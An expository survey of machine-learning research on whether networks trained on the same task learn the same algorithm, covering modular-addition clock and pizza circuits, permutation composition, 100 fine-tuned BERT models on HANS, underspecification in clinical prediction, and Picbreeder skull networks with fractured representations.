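The clock formula's 75% is not evidence that the constant-attention network was partly a clock, because a multiple of that formula explains 81% of the variance even in perfect pizza scores. The average of |cos t| is 2/π and the average of cos² t is 1/2, so the explained share is (2/π)²/(1/2) = 8/π². *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same figure for artificial data, both for the clock formula fitted to pizza scores and for the pizza formula fitted to clock scores. A better test is whether adding pizza terms improves a fit that already includes the clock terms. On artificial pizza data, adding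 them raised the explained variance by 0.19. In the study's trained networks, which learned addition modulo 31, it raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012. Distance irrelevance in those networks was at least 0.976, so trained networks can produce scores that hardly depend on a − b.

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that used the pizza mechanism but produced scores more like a clock's. It had constant attention, yet the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its scores and the pizza formula only 86%. When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute-value part of ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. They attribute the difference to weaker signals at double each neuron's main frequency, which strengthen the pizza algorithm's weak pairs as an accompanying circle does.

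Yip and colleagues also worked out how the ReLU layer doubles the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to an average vector in one particular direction, and its output weights point in a direction with twice that angle. Summing over many neurons spread around the circle approximates the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c)

taken over a full circle. They trained 151 networks with different seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and the second-strongest frequency was double the main one for about 84% of neurons. Zhong and colleagues had found that accompanying circles contributed little by the end of training. They used much stronger weight decay, which may have shrunk these circles.

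### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

Two later papers by largely the same group argue that these networks are more alike than the names suggest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which states that if a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors, the remainders after dividing by each of those numbers determine the remainder after dividing by the modulus. For example, to compute 7 + 10 modulo 12, note that the sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both properties is 5.

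A cosine wave can pick out such remainders. Modulo 12, a wave of frequency 4 repeats every three numbers, so it depends only on the remainder after division by 3. The numbers that share a remainder form a *coset*. A prime modulus such as 59 has no divisor like 3 to use, but each wave still narrows down the answer. At frequency 17, the wave is high at 0, 7, 14, 45 and 52, because steps of 7 barely change its angle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*. In their account, every network combines several approximate cosets that contain the answer.

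By one estimate, if frequencies are chosen at random, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus n is enough to separate the correct answer from the others. With ln n frequencies, or about four for n = 59, there is an even chance that the correct answer beats all others by at least 16% of its score. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with log n.

McCracken and colleagues mainly measured how well sine waves describe individual neurons. For addition modulo 59, they trained 500 one-layer networks for each of three architectures and four widths. The input to most neurons was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, and the fit improved with width. They then trained ten networks at each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with one to four layers, and replaced the neurons' activity with fitted waves. In a large share of the settings, all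 ten networks kept 100% accuracy. Fitting the deeper layers of transformers also required waves in a + b. Another 5,000 networks, trained on addition modulo 66, tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset so broadly that, as they acknowledge, any neuron with a sinusoidal response fits the definition. The cosets therefore add little to the finding that neurons follow sine waves. The researchers treat clock and pizza as distinct mechanisms for carrying out one general strategy, much as two programs can implement the same search method.

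They also offer an explanation for the embeddings that did not look circular. Zhong and colleagues had plotted pairs of principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. If the two components come from different frequencies, the plot shows a complicated curve even though each frequency has its own circle, so the apparent difference in geometry comes from the plotting method.

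### A disc, a torus and the phases that separate them

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, made a stronger claim, namely that networks with constant and ordinary attention implement the same algorithm. They assume that the input to each first-layer neuron has the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The learned *phases* φ and ψ determine which values of a and b excite the neuron most. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the expression becomes

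cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

All neurons with this frequency then depend only on the two coordinates of the vector sum. The possible sums fill a disc, which is the pizza geometry. If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons together preserve all four coordinates, (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb). These points form a *torus*, a doughnut-shaped surface with one circle for each input.

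The disc is a linear projection of the torus, obtained by adding the coordinates of a to those of b. This projection loses information. For 3 + 9 and 0 + 6 modulo 12, the torus has separate points, (0, 1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, −1, 0), but both pairs lie at the centre of the disc. Linear regression therefore predicts the disc perfectly from the torus, but explains only half the variance of the torus from the disc.

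To test this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as their examples of a clock and a pizza. In the frequency cluster they show for each network, the first-layer inputs formed a disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. In a network that concatenates the two input vectors instead of adding them, the first-layer inputs formed a torus, with about a quarter of the variance in each of four dimensions.

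They then compared constant attention, ordinary attention, direct addition and concatenation in 703 trained networks (703 of each kind, according to the appendix). For every neuron, they recorded which input pair activated it most. In all the architectures except concatenation, these peaks clustered near a = b, which means that the two phases were nearly equal. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the two kinds of attention were about 0.02 to 0.03 apart, and each was roughly 0.17 to 0.20 from concatenation. They also analyzed the holes in the shapes, using 100 seeds per model, and mostly found discs for the first three architectures and tori for concatenation.

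This is good evidence that the networks have nearly the same first-layer geometry, but not that all their computations are the same. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the older measures, the distributions of gradient symmetricity for the two kinds of attention were 0.78 apart, which they label a very strong difference. The distributions of distance irrelevance were closer, at 0.21 apart, and neither measure could classify every network. They also found a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention that responded to a wave in a + b, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. So the ideal clock may be rare, but ordinary attention still affects the calculation.

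### Multiplying permutations

A similar dispute concerns the composition of permutations. A permutation rearranges a list, and composing two means applying one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so a network for this task chooses among 120 answers. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a version in which the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs. The test pairs are new combinations of permutations it saw in training, so the network has to learn the rule for composing them.

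Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks compose permutations by multiplying matrices. A group representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the composition. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them and scores each candidate answer c by the trace, or diagonal sum, of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

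In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, traces from two kinds of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and keeping only that part of the scores lowered the loss (the error that training minimises) by 70%. Networks with other seeds used different sets of matrices. They concluded that networks share a general method but not the particular features they use to carry it out.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six, and found that nearly all neurons responded to cosets. One example of a coset is the set of all permutations that move the first object to place 5.

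Applying two permutations in turn moves the first object to place 5 if the first permutation moves it to some place m and the second moves the object at m to place 5. A neuron can test for this by adding two numbers. The first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it sends the object. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which place's object it moves to place 5. The sum is zero exactly when the two places match. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative sums as well, but a partner with the opposite signs gives a positive output for them, and together the two neurons compute the sum's absolute value.

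Both explanations can predict the same scores. Suppose the correct arrangement is BACDE and a candidate is BADCE. They agree in three places, so they share three of these cosets. If ρ is the ordinary 5 × 5 permutation matrix, the trace is also 3. The network therefore may not be multiplying matrices, even if its scores closely match the traces.

Stander and colleagues intervened on the networks to test their explanation. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, and reversing both left it at 100%. But the matrix account also predicts this, since two minus signs cancel in a product. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value was a more informative test. If pairs of neurons combine to compute absolute values, this change should help, and the average loss did fall from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.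 They also could not find the matrix lookup or the matrix products in the weights, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is +1 or −1.

The evidence favours cosets as a description of what individual neurons do, while the matrix formula remains a compact description of the scores. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues have since proposed another description, the ρ-set circuit, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks for every group operation, but they tested only modular addition. A later section covers attempts to count all the valid explanations of a small network.

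### Same at one level, different at another

Whether two modular-addition networks use the same algorithm depends on the level of description. The table compares networks that have constant attention with those that have ordinary attention.

| Level | Same or different? | A test that could show a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | same on all validation pairs | check the remaining pairs |
| General strategy | same: several frequencies, with mostly sinusoidal neurons | replace neurons with fitted waves and measure accuracy |
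| First-layer geometry | nearly the same: a disc | compare the two phases, or count dimensions (two for a disc, four for a torus) |
| Scores | overlapping, but often different | keep one circle and see whether accuracy depends on a − b |
| Operation that combines the inputs | partly different | compare the gradients for the two inputs |

How detailed a description needs to be depends on its purpose. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing how its scores depend on a − b. If only one circle survives, a pizza network should fail on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle, while a clock network should not have this weakness. A description of the general strategy is correct for both networks but does not distinguish them.

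Even the general strategy may differ in its details in models trained on other data. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how the language model Llama answers questions such as what time it is four hours after 18:00. Llama also uses waves, but the strong ones have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, which suit decimal addition rather than addition on a 24-hour clock.

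## One hundred fine-tuned language models with the same test score

Researchers can test a modular-addition network on every possible input, but they can test a language model on only a sample of English sentences, usually drawn from the same source as its training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same language model 100 times and showed how much a score on such a sample can leave out.

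The model was BERT, an early transformer from Google. BERT first learns from a large body of general text (pretraining), and its users then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a particular task. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights and were fine-tuned on the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer differed.

### The task and the shortcut

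Each example in MNLI, the training dataset, has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. For instance, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him".

A model can get this example right without understanding either sentence, by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". A second dataset, HANS, contains many pairs like this, as well as pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer.

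All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's standard development set, which they had not trained on. Two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of items on average, whereas models with independent errors would agree on at most about 73%. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 items right and the same 526 wrong. The models were close to interchangeable by the first two grades of sameness described earlier, equal scores and equal predictions.

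On the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, the models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The hypothesis never follows from the premise in these pairs, and guessing would be right half the time. The table lists the five kinds of pair in this category.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
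| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Every copy was right on at least 93% of the overlapping pairs where the hypothesis does follow, so the better copies, near 55%, were not simply answering "entailment" less often and must have learned something about sentence structure. What they learned did not extend to passives. All 100 copies answered "entailment" on nearly every passive pair, whether or not the hypothesis followed.

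McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different weight settings fit MNLI equally well, so the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one a copy reaches. They propose adding training examples that contradict the shortcut, or using models with a stronger built-in bias toward syntax.

### Two regions of weights

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared the weights of the same 100 models. For two models with weights A and B, they blended the weights as αA + (1 − α)B, with α running from 0 to 1, and measured each blend's loss on MNLI. The two models lie in the same valley of the loss landscape if the loss stays low along the whole line, but a barrier separates them if it rises in the middle.

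Among the five best and five worst models on the misleading overlap pairs, the barriers were mainly between good models and bad ones. Juneja and colleagues then grouped all 100 models by the size of the barriers between them, using only MNLI data, and found one large group and one group of 12. The large group averaged 30.1% on the overlap pairs. The small group averaged 9.6%, and none of its models scored above about 16%.

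They call the large group syntax-aware and the small one syntax-unaware, but both groups use shortcuts. Models in the small group tended to do better on pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". A model has to recognise "the artist slept" as a complete clause before it can wrongly assume that any clause in the premise is true. The small group seems to avoid this mistake because it ignores clause structure.

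Two models can behave identically and still have a barrier between them. Averaging the XOR difference network with a copy whose two neurons have been swapped cancels all the incoming weights, so the blend outputs 0 for every input, although both originals compute |x₁ − x₂|. Juneja and colleagues therefore looked for a reordering of neurons that would align the BERT models. The best match they found was the existing order, but their method may have missed a better one.

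Their other results limit the finding in several ways:

- The two groups' MNLI scores were not quite equal, at 84.4% and 83.9%. The gap is only about 50 items, but it is large compared with the variation within each group.
- The barriers exist only along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between the groups on which the MNLI loss hardly changed while the loss on the overlap pairs rose to a peak.
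- RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, did better on the overlap pairs and formed no clear groups.
- The grouping also largely disappeared in BERT when they trained the output layer first and the rest of the network afterwards.

So the split is not a general property of language models or of this task. It did recur among 100 BERT models fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions, but the two groups' scores on reworded questions were only about one point apart. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one model out of 48 was cut off from the rest, and it did best on sentences from new sources.

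### What the activations showed

Blending weights does not show which layers differ. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the overlap pairs. They stitched the first layers of one model to the remaining layers of another and measured accuracy on MNLI. They used no connecting layer because models fine-tuned from the same weights should still have matching neurons.

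Stitching hardly reduced accuracy when less than about three-quarters of the layers came from the first model, even between a good model and a bad one. Beyond that point, combining models from different groups lowered accuracy significantly, while combining models from the same group still hardly lowered it. CKA similarly separated the groups only in the late layers.

Brown and colleagues conclude that the models share generally useful early features and settle on a strategy in their final layers. But the early layers may be similar just because all the models began with identical layers and fine-tuning changed the early ones very little. The late differences show where the groups diverge but not what either group computes there. Brown and colleagues chose the two groups by their HANS scores and did not try to sort all 100 models without using those scores.

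Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, had already tested all 100 models. They took the most accurate model on the overlap pairs as a reference and measured how much every other model's activations on MNLI sentences differed from it. They then checked whether models that differed more from the reference also had a larger gap in accuracy on the overlap pairs. Averaged over BERT's 12 layers, the rank correlation was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance (the mismatch that remains after rotating one representation onto the other as closely as possible) and 0.57 for a measure based on canonical correlation. Activations on ordinary sentences therefore contain some information about how a model will do on unusual ones, although choosing the reference model required HANS.

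The correlations were much lower when the models did not share their pretraining. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned 100 smaller BERT models from ten separate pretraining runs and tested them on sentences with antonyms and on numerical reasoning. The same three measures had correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 for antonyms and 0.03 to 0.12 for numbers. A newer measure in *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reaches 0.41 and 0.20. Separately pretrained models probably differ in many ways unrelated to antonyms or numbers, and a single similarity score combines all of these differences.

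### Underspecification in a hospital

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This is the Rashomon effect again, but they are concerned with how such models behave when people use them in other settings.

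In one example, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 recurrent networks, which process a record step by step, to predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead. They used data from the records of 703,782 patients and trained each of three architectures with five seeds. On a standard measure of how well the predicted risks pick out the real cases, all 15 networks scored between 34.59 and 36.61.

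Doctors diagnose kidney injury from a blood test for creatinine. Most patients have the test in the morning as part of a routine panel, but those who need closer monitoring also have it at other times, often with fewer accompanying tests. A model can therefore predict kidney injury partly from the patient's physiology and partly from when and how staff order tests. These ordering patterns may be useless for prediction in a hospital with different routines.

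D'Amour and colleagues shifted all the times in the test records by a fixed amount, then also removed every blood test outside a basic panel of seven. The networks' scores fell and spread further apart, especially after both changes. That spread is not due to seeds alone, because the 15 networks include three architectures. But two networks that differed only in their seed also responded very differently. One's risk estimates changed far more than the other's, and most of the decisions that flipped were for different patients or times in the two networks.

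The changes were an imperfect test of reliance on hospital routine, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contain some medical information. However, a network trained without any time stamps matched the standard score, so the original task did not require the models to use them.

In this respect, underspecification differs from a better-known kind of failure. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a model trained on such photographs can learn to look for the ink. If the marks contain information that the rest of the image lacks, the most accurate model on those photographs has to use them, so every well-trained copy will have the same flaw. With underspecification, some equally accurate copies may not have the flaw, but researchers can't identify them with the usual test.

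D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS experiment with a larger BERT, fine-tuning each of five pretrained versions 20 times. MNLI accuracy again stayed within about one percentage point. Its rank correlation with HANS accuracy was 0.07, so picking the model with the best MNLI score would have been little better than picking at random for finding one that does well on HANS. Scores on different stress tests were also mostly weakly correlated with one another, so a model selected for doing well on HANS might still handle numbers or spelling errors poorly.

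### Repeating the pretraining

Repeating a language model's pretraining takes far more computation than repeating its fine-tuning, which is a short final stage. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated pretraining for small models that predict the next word, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed changed both the starting weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

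For a given size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, with two exceptions. The models' individual answers were much less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at around 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, two models with that kappa would choose the same answer about 62% of the time. The 100 BERT copies had a kappa of roughly 0.9 on MNLI, but the comparison is loose because they shared their pretraining and were better at their task.

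Linear readouts of grammar, names, sentiment and topic performed about equally well across seeds, and on this basis Van der Wal and colleagues describe the representations as similar. But equal readout scores do not show that the models arrange this information the same way. The paper's only direct comparison of directions in activation space was between successive stages of the same run, not between runs.

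The two exceptions were both among the ten largest models, and their performance dropped suddenly during training. Simple statistics of their weights had begun to differ from those of the other eight long before their scores did, so looking inside the models could have given an early warning. However, the method was not ready for that use, because it needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final score reliably.

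Seeds also appeared to change how strongly the models favoured gender stereotypes, but van der Wal and colleagues think small or badly written tests explain most of this variation. An unreliable test can make similar models look different, so a wide spread of scores is not always evidence of different strategies.

### Forcing a network to find another solution

Varying the random seed finds only the solutions that training tends to reach. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for others. They trained one recurrent network on a task in the usual way, then trained a second on the same task with a penalty that increased with how well its activity linearly predicted the first network's activity. They trained a third network to differ from both.

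Qian and Pehlevan penalised prediction of the old network's activity from the new network's. This prevents the new network from keeping the old solution and merely adding a lot of irrelevant activity that the old network cannot predict, which would reduce a penalty applied in the other direction. They exempted the part of the activity that drives the output, since any two networks that solve the task must share it.

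In one of the three tasks, the network sees an angle, remembers it during a delay and then reports it. All 40 ordinarily trained networks (ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights) stored the angle as activity that settled at one point on a ring and stayed there until the delay ended. In the penalised network, the activity kept rotating, and so did the direction that encoded the angle. The other two tasks were adding up one of two noisy signals and remembering the last pulse on each of three channels, and there too the penalised networks used oscillations where ordinary networks used stable resting states.

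The ordinary networks usually did better under the conditions they had trained on. In the angle task, the second network was clearly better than the ordinary ones when the input was very noisy and the delay long, but worse when the delay was short. The third network was moderately better than the ordinary ones at the other two tasks under heavy noise, but never better at the angle task. These comparisons seem to use only one penalised network of each kind per task, so they show that an unusual solution can be more robust, but not that this is generally true. They also show that 40 matching networks are weak evidence that a task has only one solution.

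### Invisible in every output, or only on the chosen test

No behavioural test can detect swapped neurons in the XOR difference network, but the differences among the 100 BERT models barely showed on MNLI and were obvious on HANS. A researcher with only one test score cannot tell which kind of difference two models have. Proving that a difference can never affect the output requires an argument about the weights, like the algebra for symmetries, however many tests the models pass. A single input that produces different outputs is enough to prove that two models compute different functions.

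In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Turner, Dabholkar and Barak studied how much of this one can learn from activity during the ordinary task. They trained 400 small recurrent networks on each of three tasks. In one task, a network receives a "ready" pulse, then a "set" pulse 20 to 50 steps later, and must produce a "go" pulse after the same interval again. Unlike the ordinary networks in Qian and Pehlevan's tasks, these networks found several kinds of solution without any penalty.

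One network followed separate paths through its activity space for the two waiting periods. Another used a single path for both, and the "set" pulse moved it back to an earlier point on that path. Both performed well on the trained intervals. When Turner and colleagues delayed the "set" pulse beyond 50 steps, the second network reached the end of its path and produced "go" before "set" arrived. Its activity during ordinary trials was a sign of this error, because the path after "ready" led straight to the output.

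Turner and colleagues could not have inferred other errors from their plots of activity on ordinary trials. For example, the first network would produce another "go" if it received an extra "set" pulse after finishing a trial. Across all 400 networks, measurements of ordinary activity only partly predicted which kind of solution a network had.

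## One image drawn by an evolved network and by a trained one

Turner and colleagues could only partly infer from ordinary trials how their recurrent networks would behave in other conditions. A network that draws one small picture is easier to study, because a researcher can display its output and all its internal activity for every input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. People bred one on a website, and the researchers trained the other to reproduce the first one's image.

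### Networks that turn coordinates into colours

Both networks are *compositional pattern-producing networks*, which take a pixel's position and return its colour. The inputs are the coordinates x and y, the distance from the centre and a constant, and the outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on all 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 grid produces the picture, and the task includes no other inputs.

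Each hidden neuron also has one activation per pixel, so its activations form an image. Each of these images is a column of the representation matrix R, and a researcher can view them to see how the network builds up the skull, neuron by neuron.

The neurons use a mixture of functions, including sines and bell curves. A bell curve has the same value at x and −x, so a single neuron can make a pattern symmetric. Any later neuron that receives x only through that one will also have a symmetric output.

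### Breeding a skull and training a copy

The website, Picbreeder, showed a user 15 pictures at a time. The user chose one or more as parents, and the site mutated and recombined their networks to make the next 15. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from. Its algorithm, NEAT, starts with small networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections. Picbreeder set no target, so users could follow whatever looked interesting. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before any picture resembled a skull.

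Evolved networks have irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a standard layered one by adding neurons that pass a value on to the next layer, which leaves the computation unchanged. They then gave the same layered architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical, but very small pixel errors remain after training, so the two networks don't compute exactly the same function.

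In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some neurons show the outline of the skull, and others show the eyes, nose or mouth. Only 24 neurons have a pattern that no earlier layer contains. The trained network has far more distinct patterns, many with fine, irregular detail that looks little like a skull. The left and right sides of its patterns do not match in any of the 12 layers before the output.

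The researchers found similar contrasts for a butterfly and an apple. The trained butterfly network builds the two wings separately, and the trained apple network does not separate the apple from its stem and background. Networks with only ReLU neurons also developed irregular patterns, so the unusual mixture of activation functions is not the cause.

### Changing the weights

A smaller example shows why the way a network produces symmetry could matter. Suppose the brightness at each point in a picture should be |x|, the distance from the vertical midline. One network has a single hidden neuron that computes |x|, with an output weight w = 1. Another has two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) for the right half and ReLU(−x) for the left, with output weights a = b = 1. Both networks draw the same picture. Raising w to 2 brightens both halves, but raising a to 2 brightens only the right half.

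Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time in the skull networks and looked at the resulting pictures. In the evolved network, one weight changes how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. Most changes preserve the symmetry. In the trained network, almost every change distorts the skull and breaks the symmetry. The researchers printed typical examples chosen to show each network at its best, and they published the full set.

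The trained network might still be orderly in some basis other than its individual neurons. In the two-neuron example, the sum of the activations is |x| and their difference is x. If the pixels are evenly spaced, these are also the principal components. In this basis, the output depends on one symmetric feature, just as in the one-neuron network. So Kumar and colleagues computed the principal components of each layer in the trained skull network. Their patterns looked slightly more organised than those of individual neurons, but far less organised than those of the evolved network.

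Principal components are only one of many possible bases, so the researchers also changed a random column of weights in a random direction, which is equivalent to changing one weight in a randomly rotated basis. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one did not. However, this test cannot rule out that an orderly basis exists. In the two-neuron network, a random change to a and b will almost never change both equally, so it breaks the symmetry even though their sum and difference form an orderly basis. The random changes show that the trained skull's symmetry is fragile in most directions.

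### Fractured and unified representations

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because information about one concept is split into disconnected pieces, so separate mechanisms do the same job in different contexts. It is entangled because properties that should be independent affect one another, as when a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which has one mechanism for each regularity and keeps independent properties separate. They hypothesise that networks trained towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tend to develop fractured entangled representations.

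These definitions have no numerical threshold, and the evidence, which covers three small images, consists mostly of pictures judged by eye. The evolved and trained networks also differ in several ways at once: human selection, the absence of a target, gradual growth and the search algorithm. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests a fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

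The training data may matter too. The trained network was trained on one image of a skull with its mouth in one position, so nothing in the data favoured a separate control for the mouth. The breeders repeatedly chose among variants, and their choices may have favoured one. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network on many skulls to see whether it learns that they are all symmetric, but did not run this experiment.

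The larger claims about language models are conjectures. Kumar and colleagues suggest three costs:

- A fractured model may generalise poorly where examples are scarce, because it applies a principle only in the contexts where it learned it.
- It may be less creative, because a new variation on an idea has to preserve most of the idea's regularities.
- It may learn less efficiently, because improving one copy of a skill leaves the other copies unchanged.

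The weight changes are relevant to the second and third of these because they show which pictures lie close to the skull. Similarly, the orthogonal and sheared linear networks gave identical outputs but generalised differently when trained on something new. But Kumar and colleagues did not train the two skull networks on a further task, so even for the skull, the harm to later learning is an inference.

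### What a counting mistake can show

One of Kumar and colleagues' examples from language models is a counting question for GPT-3, a model from 2020. When asked how many things someone has if they have 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When the question used 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese instead, it answered 10 in all three. They regard this as clear evidence that GPT-3 used different algorithms for different objects.

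The evidence is weaker than that. It consists of six answers, and a single adding mechanism could also fail if the words for animals interfered with its inputs, which would be entanglement without fracture. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it may have acquired one general way of counting or learned enough separate rules to cover every case. Its correct answers fit both explanations, so deciding between them requires looking inside the model.

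Their newer examples also don't show why a skill failed to transfer from one context to another. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but not the words, and it could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's.

### The case that trained networks are already orderly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that researchers have mistaken order in neural networks for disorder. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. It begins with InceptionV1, an early image classifier with a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took such neurons as evidence that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they run out of neurons, an idea called *superposition*. According to a news report by newsroomamerica.com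 (2026), Cammarata's explanation is that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

If so, the neuron is an example of reuse, which a unified representation requires. A pattern that looks entangled can therefore have a simple description that observers have missed, and this could also be true of some patterns in the trained skull network.

Cammarata also reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

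In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) cites further evidence from a companion post by Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9% in models that send each word through a few specialised sub-networks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can trace a language model's computations through a small number of individual neurons. But a small average increase in loss can hide a large effect on some tasks. For example, two language models could no longer solve school mathematics problems after half their final dimensions were removed.

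Other researchers are sceptical. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

Even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, a network made of them could still be fractured. One neuron might respond only to the skull's left eye socket and another only to the right. Each would be easy to interpret, but the network would lack a single mechanism for both sockets. Cammarata's evidence therefore counts more against entanglement than against fracture.

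In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested entanglement more directly. They generated sequences from five independent hidden processes and combined the five outputs at each step into a single symbol whose label didn't reveal its parts. A transformer trained to predict the next symbol could track every combination of the processes' states, which would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which would take 5 × 2 = 10.

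The trained transformers came close to the second solution. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations, whereas 135 would have been needed if the models had tracked every combination. The parts of the activation space devoted to different processes were nearly at right angles. The main models had only 120 dimensions, too few for the 242 needed to track every combination in full, but models with 480 gave similar results. When the researchers added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, the models still began with about ten dimensions and only later used more.

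Shai and colleagues say this finding supports the optimism that Kumar and colleagues question. It shows that ordinary gradient descent can separate independent factors without anything added to encourage separation. However, Shai and colleagues' data contained many combinations of the five processes, whereas the skull network was trained on only one picture. Storing factors separately also doesn't guarantee that a network uses one mechanism wherever the same rule applies.

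### Wiring and depth

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, asked whether gradient descent could find more orderly solutions to the Picbreeder images with a different architecture. They kept an evolved network's sparse wiring, replaced its trainable weights with random ones and retrained it. With suitable settings, some of the hidden patterns became symmetric, but the result was fragile. Kumar and colleagues had found that none of three training runs on the skull's original irregular wiring reproduced the picture.

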